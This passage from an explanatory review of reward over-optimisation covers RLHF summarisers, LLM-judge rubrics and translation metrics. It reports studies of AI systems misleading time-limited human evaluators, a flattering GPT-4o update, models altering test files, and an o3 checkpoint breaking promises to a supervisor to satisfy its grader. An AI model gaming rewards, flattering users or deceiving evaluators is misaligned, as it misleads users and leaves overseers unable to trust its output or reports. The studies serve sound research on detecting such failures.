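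One policy ended about 250 nats from the starting policy, compared with 19 nats under a fairly light penalty in the same project. Its summaries all follow one template. All eight published examples contain three question marks in a row, the words "negatively effecting", the same insult and a closing plea for help. For a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics, the summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The summaries are barely readable, but Stiennon and colleagues note that they still convey the rough gist of the posts.

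The policy may have learned to add the closing plea because its reward model gave higher scores to summaries that ended that way. In a separate test, the researchers took good summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" at the end. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the altered version higher about 66% of the time, while one with 6.7 billion did so only about 25% of the time. The smaller model's result makes the explanation plausible, but the test used a later reward model than the one the policy had exploited.

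Over-optimisation also occurred with a proxy that was not neural. Stiennon and colleagues applied best-of-n, with n up to 2,048, to ROUGE, a word-overlap measure used for summaries much as BLEU is used for translations. Human preference peaked sooner than it did with the reward models, and at a much lower level. Labellers also judged best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average reward to be about equally good, although the PPO policies had moved further from the starting policy. These human judgements support the later finding that the proxy score is a better scale than KL divergence for comparing the two methods.

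Lower agreement between a proxy and human judges is weaker evidence of over-optimisation than a peak. The larger reward model agreed with labellers on about 70% of pairs from a policy trained only on human-written summaries, and 62% from a policy trained with human feedback. But agreement between labellers also fell, from 71% to 60%, so some of the drop must come from the second policy's summaries being harder to tell apart.

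### When human judgement is the proxy

The 250-nat summaries are obviously bad. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks in which mistakes are harder to spot. It separates three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and the training reward, which imitates that person's judgement. The first is the true objective and the other two are proxies for it.

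The first task was reading comprehension. Each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. Three to five people with no time limit had established which answer was correct. The second task was to write a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests for the problem, 34 on average.

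The researchers used PPO to train two models of about 7 billion parameters, one for each task. For reading comprehension they tried two reward models. One was trained on human verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the researchers watched how people checked programs. Their evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers set the programming reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

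For the final evaluation, 35 experienced readers had three minutes for each reading question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and were paid more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Human verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
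|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its increase cannot come from a different mix of questions. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than random guessing: they were wrong more than half the time on questions with two options.

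Readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so less careful evaluation does not explain the result. The averages were not due to a few gullible people either, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF. Evaluators' comments suggest that the model's invented evidence had become more plausible and its arguments more consistent. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed all of an evaluator's tests, although the model had never seen those tests.

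Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Those models did become more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. A reward model learns people's weaknesses along with their standards, so a policy that exploits those weaknesses will also fool people. An experiment using human approval as the true objective would have shown an improvement in all three settings.

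The study compares only two points, before and after training, and correctness stayed roughly level between them. It therefore shows a gain in the proxy without a gain in quality, which is a weaker finding than quality peaking and then declining. The proxy that training exploited was the judgement of people short of time. This does not imply that human judgement is useless as a standard, since people with enough time supplied the correct answers to the reading questions. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits or the evaluators' expertise, so it is unclear how far more time or skill would have protected the evaluators.

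### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI also used people's approval both to reward and to check the flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. The fullest source is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the update's release.

Besides the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the update included changes meant to make better use of fresher data and of memory, the feature that carries information about a user into later conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings probably increased the flattery because they can favour agreeable answers. Memory also made it worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from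 earlier the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The update did well in offline tests and in a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so the trial relied partly on the same kind of data as the new reward. A model that had learned to get approving ratings would be likely to do well in it.

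The expert testers' list of things to look for did not include flattery, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Some felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers instead, a decision it later called wrong.

Within two days of the release, the company concluded from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began fully restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. It also said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

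OpenAI's account documents the change in behaviour, the new reward, the test results and the withdrawal, but any explanation of the change, including OpenAI's own, is an inference. The company published no reward curve, no KL divergences and no comparison between versions trained with and without the thumbs signal. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the model improved during training and then got worse. The weights on the different rewards may have been wrong from the start, in which case even a little training would have made the model more flattering. The episode is good evidence that users' approval can diverge from their interests in a real product, but it provides little evidence about the shape of the over-optimisation curve.

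### Training against a language-model judge

Many developers now use a general-purpose language model as the judge during training. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that this adds another layer of approximation, because the policy learns from the judge's imitation of human values, including the judge's blind spots.

Developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a particular prompt. A rubric for a medical question might require the answer to mention a certain warning sign. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets.

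Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), of Scale AI, tested this arrangement in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models from different companies then marked the same responses against the same rubrics, so any gap between the two scores came from the marking. The weak judge disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of medical criteria and 24% of science criteria, usually because it accepted something the panel rejected. The strong judge disagreed on about 8% in both subjects. The panel members matched human graders about as well as human graders match one another.

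With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues also looked, every 25 training steps, at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% at first, 65% by the end | 63% at first, 75% by the end |
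| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These figures are conservative, because a credit counted as wrong only if every panel member agreed that it was. However, the share of wrong credits might rise somewhat even without exploitation, because once a policy has made the easy improvements, the judge's random errors account for more of the new credits. The result on HealthBench, an external medical benchmark, is therefore important. The policy trained with the weak judge reached its best score, 0.293, at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end, when it scored 0.316. When the researchers repeated the weak-judge medical experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrong credits again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Gao and colleagues likewise found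 that enlarging the policy made little difference to over-optimisation.

The weak judge granted about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but both made nearly the same kinds of mistake: they gave full credit for partly satisfied criteria, inferred claims that the response had not made, and accepted on-topic material that did not meet the requirement. The proportions of these mistakes hardly changed during training, so the policy was exploiting the same weaknesses more rather than finding new ones.

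A better judge did not solve the whole problem, because the rubric is a proxy too. When the policy was trained with the strong judge, other strong models that used the rubrics preferred it to the original model. Models that judged overall quality without a rubric preferred the original, on 78.4% of prompts according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Many criteria reward a response for including something, and few penalise it for adding something wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this explains the result, though their evidence is correlational.

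They also propose a way to tell when to stop training without a panel. They let the policy write answers while it can see the rubric, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. If the two probabilities are close, the policy already tends to write what the rubric asks for. Within each of the four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run. The measure assumes that the rubric describes a good answer, so it cannot detect the second kind of failure.

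A judge's accuracy on fixed examples is also an unreliable guide to how well it will work in training. *Checking the Checkers* cites a checklist-based judge that did worse than specialised reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but trained better policies. How well a judge works in training depends partly on whether the policy comes across the judge's mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed for studying this, in which researchers plant known biases in a judge and then train a policy against it. *Checking the Checkers* reviews experiments in which policies learned to exploit six out of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 training steps. They took longer to exploit biases that had less to do with the task.

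### When the stronger judge fails too

All of this assumes that the stronger judge can be trusted. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) argues that at least the direction of the stronger judge's scores can be. In its method, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both score the policy every 20 steps. The paper argues that a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve by a constant, so it cannot make one curve fall while the other rises.

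The argument holds for a bias that affects every response equally, but many biases depend on features that training changes. For example, if the stronger judge unfairly marks down long answers and the policy's answers grow longer, that judge's scores may fall even though the answers are improving. More worryingly, the two judges may share a bias, as a gold reward model and its proxies can, and then neither curve will show the harm.

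In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a clear case of such a shared weakness. They repeated the gold-model design with gpt-oss-120b, a 120-billion-parameter language model, as the gold judge. They used its scores, from 0 to 9, to train two kinds of smaller judge, one that gave a score immediately and one that wrote out its reasoning first. The two kinds agreed with the gold judge to a similar degree on a fixed set of examples, but they had very different effects when policies were trained against them.

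Policies trained against the judges that scored immediately showed the familiar pattern, in which the training score rose while the gold score fell. Against the reasoning judges, the gold score also rose to a very high level. When Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that these policies had learned to avoid the task in a way that the judges rated highly. This behaviour also earned high ratings from a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares responses, a policy based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B beat the baseline model about 90% of the time and ranked above several far more capable systems. Earlier trials had produced manipulative responses, so the researchers had already added a rule against them to the gold judge's instructions.

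From the gold curve alone, the researchers would have concluded that reasoning judges prevent over-optimisation. This is an extreme case of the main weakness of gold-model experiments. The reasoning judges had learned by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning, and Liu and colleagues found that the judges needed this access to produce high gold scores. The imitation may also have passed on the gold judge's weaknesses, which would fit Gao and colleagues' warning that the measured gap shrinks as the proxy comes to resemble the gold model. Inherited weaknesses cannot be the whole explanation, because the same responses also fooled GPT-4.1. A judge from another family is a better check than one from the same family, but people still have to read some of the output.

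### Policies that track their grader

All of these results could occur without the policy representing the judge. Training makes high-scoring text more likely, even if the policy contains no information about why that text scored well. A more capable model could instead learn to work out what its grader rewards and do it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking and test for it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

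Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model acts like a well-behaved one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore changed what the model had learned about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what users prefer, and never showed a model acting on either. The two had to conflict because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might reasonably infer that users prefer the same style.

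Let p be the share of programs in a given style when the grader supposedly wants that style and users do not, and let q be the share when the preferences are reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

log [p/(1 − p)] − log [q/(1 − q)].

A positive value means that the model's behaviour favours the grader. The measure uses the logarithms of the odds because a share that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move. As a check, the researchers trained three models, one each to satisfy the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified which was which, except that the behaviour of the model trained to satisfy users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

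They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's average preference for the grader over users, leadership or the law grew between the early and late checkpoints. Its preferences changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

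A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. With the roles reversed, it did so 9% of the time. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. On the log-odds scale, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint was also much more sensitive to the documents' descriptions than the early one in a test of whether it would falsify a report.

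Training that rewards cheating has a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tests by altering the test files. The model based on gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

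The results of Højmark and colleagues are relevant to the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. A policy that responds to what it has learned about its grader may exploit a weakness without first finding it by trial and error. The results do not provide another over-optimisation curve, because the researchers did not track true quality against the amount of optimisation. The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, and the researchers had to refine the documents extensively before the method worked reliably. The percentages do not describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released, because the checkpoints had no safety training.

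## Training translation systems on a learned metric

Researchers in machine translation were optimising systems against automatic scores well before RLHF. Their main method, minimum risk training, dates from 2003, and they adapted it to neural networks in 2016. They usually optimised for BLEU at first, and later often for a learned metric. Some systems trained on learned metrics improved, but others collapsed, including one that translated hundreds of unrelated sentences as the same hotel review.

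### Minimum risk training

A translation system gives each possible translation y of a source sentence x a probability P(y|x). Ordinary training raises the probability of the reference translation, word by word. In minimum risk training, the system produces its own translations, a metric scores them, and training minimises the expected loss, or risk:

risk = the sum, over all translations y, of P(y|x) × Δ(y, y*)

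Here y* is the reference and Δ measures how bad y is according to the metric. If Δ is the negative of the metric score, minimising the risk means maximising the average score of the system's own translations. This is the objective of reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, with the translation system as the policy, the source sentence as the prompt and the metric as the reward.

Nobody can sum over every possible translation, so in practice the system proposes a small set S of candidates, and their probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1:

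Q(y) = P(y|x)^α / the sum of P(y′|x)^α over all y′ in S

The exponent α controls how evenly the weight is spread. Let r(y) be the metric score of a candidate and r̄ the average score of the set, weighted by Q. Differentiating the average gives the direction of each training step:

α × the sum, over y in S, of Q(y) × (r(y) − r̄) × ∇ log P(y|x)

The last factor is the change in the network's parameters that makes y more likely. A candidate therefore gains probability if it scores above the weighted average of its set and loses probability if it scores below it. Suppose α is 1 and three candidates have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Their weighted average score is 0.69. Training pushes the first candidate's probability down with a strength of 0.045, pushes the third's up with a strength of 0.042, and hardly affects the second's.

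Because of the rescaling, minimum risk training does not quite maximise expected reward. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one adjustable parameter, in which expected reward is highest at 0.25 but minimum risk training settles at about 0.295.

Most recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which also scores candidates against one another. It samples a group of translations for each source sentence, subtracts the group's mean reward from each translation's reward and usually divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces each translation.

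### Sharpening or learning

Early results with BLEU as the reward were disappointing. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, notes that reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of Google's 2016 system but that human evaluation showed no corresponding improvement.

Choshen and colleagues suspected that the reward contributed little even to the gains in BLEU. They studied REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that samples words from the system and raises the probability of each in proportion to its reward. BLEU is never negative, so the algorithm never penalises a sampled word, and it most often samples words that already have high probability. Training therefore tends to sharpen the distribution, concentrating probability on the most likely words. Earlier research had found that sharpening alone can improve BLEU.

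To test this, they trained a German-to-English system with BLEU as the reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. They then repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, and the score rose to 30.72. In a simulation with a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, REINFORCE made the correct word the most likely within 100,000 steps only if that word had started as the second most likely. When the real system did not rank the correct word first, it ranked it fourth or lower about half the time.

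Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, obtained different results. Their systems gained at most 0.09 BLEU with a constant reward. Informative rewards added only about half a point when the system had already trained on the same data, but much more when it had to adapt to a new kind of text. In that case, BLEU rose from 20.4 to 24.9 with a policy-gradient method like REINFORCE and to 27.1 with minimum risk training. Rescaling the rewards so that some were negative improved BLEU without making the output distribution sharper.

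The two studies are compatible if the system Choshen and colleagues tested had little left to learn from BLEU. Their explanation also depends on the algorithm. With a constant reward, r(y) − r̄ is zero for every candidate, so neither minimum risk training nor GRPO changes the system. Sharpening may still occur with these methods, but only when rewards differ between candidates. With learned metrics, the type of failure depended on the metric, which is further evidence that rewards matter.

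### BLEURT as the reward

Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, asked whether training on BLEURT would improve translations or just exploit the network behind the metric. They trained systems to translate German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English. For each source sentence, the system generated ten candidate translations. Training then raised the system's own score for the candidate with the highest BLEURT score relative to the one with the lowest. This method needs less memory than minimum risk training, which must process every candidate.

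| Source language | BLEURT, before and after | BLEU, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.167 → 0.195 | 30.2 → 28.9 |
| Romanian | 0.069 → 0.077 | 34.1 → 34.2 |
| Russian | 0.086 → 0.155 | 34.2 → 33.1 |
| Japanese | 0.154 → 0.202 | 28.8 → 20.8 |

For Russian, BLEURT rose by 0.069, only about a seventh of the standard deviation of BLEURT scores across individual sentences (0.48). This is an 80% increase, but the percentage is misleading because the zero point of this version of BLEURT has no special meaning. The loss of 8 BLEU points for Japanese is more striking. Training on a smoothed form of BLEU changed BLEURT and BLEU scores only slightly.

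Crowd workers then compared the systems on three of the language pairs, with 50 sentences for each comparison and three workers per sentence. They judged adequacy (whether the meaning was right), fluency and coverage (whether anything was missing). Across the three pairs, the BLEURT-trained system beat the original on coverage in 23% of cases and lost in 17%. On adequacy it won in 24% and lost in 22%, and on fluency it won and lost equally often. Coverage was the only criterion on which it won more often than it lost in all three pairs.

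Shu and colleagues conclude that the training brought meaningful improvement. Their evidence is thin, because a lead of six percentage points in at most 150 comparisons is a difference of at most nine sentences. The system trained on smoothed BLEU had a larger lead over the original on adequacy, 26% to 16%, though it did slightly worse than the BLEURT system when workers compared the two directly. The workers also judged translations against the reference and did not need to know the source language.

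The human evaluation is better evidence that the training did no great harm. For Japanese, where BLEU fell by more than a quarter, workers preferred the BLEURT-trained system on adequacy in 26% of cases and the original in 29%. The researchers also read 40 translations on which BLEURT had risen sharply while smoothed BLEU had fallen, and judged 25 better than before and five worse. Some of the drop in BLEU therefore reflects its known weakness with paraphrases.

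### The universal translation

Two years later, Yan, Wang and colleagues from Nanjing University and ByteDance ran a much broader experiment and found that training on BLEURT could ruin a translation system. Their paper, *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023), used minimum risk training with six metrics: BLEU, BLEURT, COMET, UniTE, BERTScore and BARTScore. UniTE is a learned metric similar to COMET. BERTScore and BARTScore do not learn from human ratings. BERTScore compares the vectors that a language model assigns to the words of the translation and the reference, and BARTScore is based on the probability a language model assigns to the text.

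The researchers trained systems in both directions between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish. They first trained each system on reference translations, then used minimum risk training with 12 candidates per sentence. From each run they kept the version with the highest score on the metric used for training, so a run could continue while its scores on other metrics fell. The table gives the relative changes for English-to-German. UniTE appears twice because the researchers tested it with and without the source sentence.

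| Metric used as reward | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +5% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −574% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −435% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | +13% |
| UniTE (reference only) | +19% | −32% | +3% |
| UniTE (source and reference) | +22% | −39% | −4% |

A fall of more than 100% means that a score went from positive to negative. The percentages are not comparable between metrics, which have different scales. Training on BLEURT or BARTScore made scores on every other metric collapse, while training on COMET or UniTE lowered BLEU somewhat without a collapse.

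The BLEURT-trained system had learned to ignore the source. In its output for the 3,003 test sentences, one German sentence appeared 689 times and a version that differs by one capital letter appeared another 386 times, so the two made up more than a third of the output. The sentence is a clumsy hotel review that praises the location and the staff twice and contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "helphelpful". Yan and colleagues call it a universal translation because BLEURT scores it highly whatever the reference. On a scale of roughly 0 to 1, it scored 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.90 against the single letter "a".

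Training on BARTScore produced a different universal translation. The German-to-English system repeated "Mallorca!" over and over, and its two most common outputs of this kind appeared 141 and 137 times.

The collapse fits the strict definition of over-optimisation if other metrics are used as a proxy for true quality. COMET and UniTE rose with BLEURT early in the English-to-German run, then fell while BLEURT was still climbing towards its peak at step 5,750. There was no human evaluation, but a hotel review is clearly not a translation of a news report.

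BLEURT's failures depended on the target language. On English-to-Chinese, the BLEURT score rose by 29% while BLEU fell by 97%, and on English-to-Finnish BLEU halved. In all three directions into English, BLEU fell by no more than 7% and COMET improved. This may be why Shu and colleagues, who translated only into English, saw no collapse. BARTScore failed in five of the six directions.

### Why some metrics collapsed

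Yan and colleagues propose two causes. First, the English-German training corpus contains many near-identical hotel reviews, with phrases such as "The room was clean and comfortable", so a translation system can easily produce another one. Second, BLEURT scores such sentences too highly, which they suggest is because its own training data comes partly from translation corpora. Both are necessary because the optimiser can only reinforce a bad translation that the system sometimes produces and the metric overrates.

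The second cause is how a metric calculates its scores. BARTScore gives high scores to probable text, and language models assign high probability to simple repetition. When the researchers reversed the calculation and scored how well the translation predicted the reference, the system developed a new fault, learning suffixes that it could attach to a correct translation without lowering the score.

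Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not isolate either. One could test the first directly by retraining BLEURT without the repetitive data and checking whether the universal translation disappeared.

It is less clear why COMET and UniTE did not collapse, and Yan and colleagues say only that these metrics may be more robust. Access to the source sentence cannot be the whole reason, because the version of UniTE without it did not collapse either. Both metrics build on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, which might help with languages other than English. But the shared base also weakens the evidence that they are robust. Scores from metrics built on the same language model tended to rise and fall together during training, so COMET and UniTE are poor checks on each other. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds a fault in one metric only when some other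 metric does not share it. Training on COMET lowered English-to-German BLEU by 15%, and without human ratings nobody can tell how much of that drop came from harmless rewording.

### A likelihood term and a second metric

The researchers tried two remedies on English-to-German. One combines minimum risk training with the ordinary loss on reference translations:

loss = λ × (risk) + (1 − λ) × (−log probability of the reference)

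With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, the collapse disappeared. The learned metrics improved, and BLEU and BERTScore stayed level. The second term restrains the system as a KL penalty does, but pulls it towards human translations rather than its own starting point. This loss is high for a system that always produces a universal translation, because such a system gives almost no probability to the references.

The other remedy is to train on two metrics at once, much as some developers combine several reward models. Combining BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET worked, and the combination with COMET raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%. The hotel review scores well on BLEURT but badly on the other metric, so training no longer favours it. The repetition also disappeared. After training on BLEURT alone, the entropy of the output, a measure of its variety, was 6.58 bits, equivalent to fewer than 100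 equally common sentences. With either combination it was 11.55 bits, the same as for the references and the highest possible value for 3,003 sentences.

These results show that the remedies prevent a collapse, but they do not show that the translations improved, because all the evidence comes from metrics. Combining metrics also helps only if they have different faults. The approach is still used. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that training on either COMET or its quality-estimation relative CometKiwi alone made BLEU fall rapidly and led to translations with vague paraphrases and copied source words, and that adding BLEU to the reward stabilised training.

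### Rewards without references

A likelihood term and a reference-based metric both need human translations, which are scarce for most of the world's languages. Quality estimation (QE) does not, so it could in principle improve translation into any language the metric covers. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mending the Holes* with MetricX, the leading QE metric in the WMT24 metrics evaluation.

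They found that both MetricX and xCOMET, a recent relative of COMET, miss several kinds of serious error. In one case, where the task was to translate an English sentence into Chinese, MetricX gave an English paraphrase a score of −0.66 on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. The metrics also gave high scores to translations that were in the wrong language or contained invented additions.

One exploit relied on the metrics' input format. MetricX and xCOMET can score a translation with or without a reference, which follows the translation in the input. A model with half a billion parameters learned to write its translation twice, and the metric treated the second copy as a reference that the first matched perfectly. The model eventually did this every time, though larger models did not.

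Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train LLaMAX, an 8-billion-parameter model that covers more than 100 languages, with MetricX as the only reward. The share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 8% to 92%. MetricX receives the source and the translation but not the requested language, so the reward did not discourage translating into a different one. A light KL penalty during training did not prevent the switch.

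Their remedy, called WALAR, adds two checks. If a language-identification program finds that the output is in the wrong language, the reward is −25, the lowest possible MetricX score. Otherwise it is

MetricX score + 20 × word-alignment score.

The word-alignment score measures whether the translation covers the source without adding to it. A multilingual model turns each word into a vector, and a source word and a translated word form a pair if their vectors are similar enough. With w pairs, m source words and n translated words, the score is 2w/(m + n). Omissions reduce the number of pairs, and additions increase n. The score has its own weakness, because a word copied from the source aligns perfectly with itself. The researchers therefore added a program that finds and removes fragments in another language before the alignment.

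They trained on 254,000 source sentences in 1,016 language directions and tested on 1,414 directions. The next table gives LLaMAX's results when translating from the seven main test languages. SpBLEU is a multilingual version of BLEU. The xCOMET scores count any output in the wrong language as a complete failure.

| Reward | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX | 1.5 | 0.01 |
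| MetricX and language check | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| WALAR | 18.1 | 70.3 |

With only the language check, xCOMET improved while spBLEU fell below its starting value. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to over-long translations. The original model's translations averaged 83 tokens, against 62 for the references. Training with this reward reduced the average only to 79, while WALAR reduced it to 65.

WALAR's gains also appear on measures it did not use. Across all 1,414 translation directions, the average score from Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose language model, rose from 57 to 67 out of 100. Native speakers also compared the trained and original models in two directions, without knowing which was which. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases and rated the two equal in 34%. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 39%. Two directions are a small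 sample, but the trained model's lead is much clearer than the one Shu and colleagues found.

Some of the gain did not depend on reinforcement learning. The researchers also drew 32 translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest WALAR reward and used it for ordinary supervised training. This achieved about 70% of the improvement in spBLEU but only 36% of the improvement in xCOMET. The extra benefit of reinforcement learning was largest on xCOMET, a learned metric of the same general kind as the reward, so some of that benefit may be an artefact. Liu and colleagues had a similar worry and used spBLEU to choose the weight of 20, although lower weights gave better MetricX scores.

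A QE reward does not always lead to such drastic failures. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) trained the translation model NLLB-200 with a reward that averaged CometKiwi and a measure of how close the translation is in meaning to the source. Overlap with references improved for all 13 target languages. They suspected exploitation of the reward only for Yoruba, where the larger of their two models gained slightly on overlap but lost slightly on an independent version of COMET, though the loss is small enough to be noise.

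### Scoring candidates together

WALAR repairs known faults one at a time. Another approach is to change how the reward model compares translations. GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group, so if every candidate gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the system learns nothing from that group. An ordinary metric, however, scores each translation independently of the others. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model judges often gave several candidates the maximum score. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it to between 28% and 64% of candidates, depending on the test set, when it scored them one at a time, and to between 22% and 40% when it scored them together.

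The group relative reward model (GRRM) takes the source and up to four translations together as input, generates a comparison, ranks the translations and then scores them. It is a 7-billion-parameter language model that was first trained on about 19,000 Chinese-English examples ranked by Gemini. A second round of training rewarded it for putting pairs of translations in the right order.

For comparison, the researchers trained two reward models that score one translation at a time, using the same Chinese-English sources. One was a Bradley-Terry model of the kind used in RLHF, and the other generated reasoning before giving a score. They then used each reward, along with BLEURT and CometKiwi, to train the same translation system on ten languages. The scores below are out of 100 and come from the language model gpt-oss-120b, which was given the reference translations.

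| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven European languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| BLEURT | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 |
| CometKiwi | 88.8 | 84.5 | 75.4 |
| Bradley-Terry model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| Single-translation model with reasoning | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

The two systems trained on single-translation reward models tended to produce English regardless of the target language. Testing them only on Chinese-to-English translation would not have revealed this problem, because English was the correct output language and both systems had improved on that task.

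Accuracy on fixed examples would not have predicted the Bradley-Terry model's failure. On five test sets with human ratings, it ordered an average of 62.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 62.5% for GRRM. GRRM's advantage came from a sixth set of idioms, slang and technical terms, where the models had to tell an expert's translation from a machine's. GRRM was right 74% of the time and the Bradley-Terry model 59%. Rubric-based judges showed a similar mismatch between benchmark accuracy and usefulness in training.

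BLEURT's result is surprising because the same version, BLEURT-20, collapsed in the experiment by Yan and colleagues. The later study used a much larger starting model, a different algorithm and an additional loss term to stabilise training, and we cannot tell which of these made the difference. Whether a metric is safe to optimise evidently depends on the system and the training procedure as well as on the metric.

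GRRM has had less human scrutiny than WALAR. Gemini supplied its training labels and other language models judged the final translations, so any bias that these models share would go undetected. Yang and colleagues also point out that a relative score can reward the best of a bad group. If all the candidates are in the wrong language, GRRM may still rank one of them first, and training will reinforce it. WALAR would give them all −25, leaving no difference for GRPO to reinforce.

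## Choosing translations with a metric

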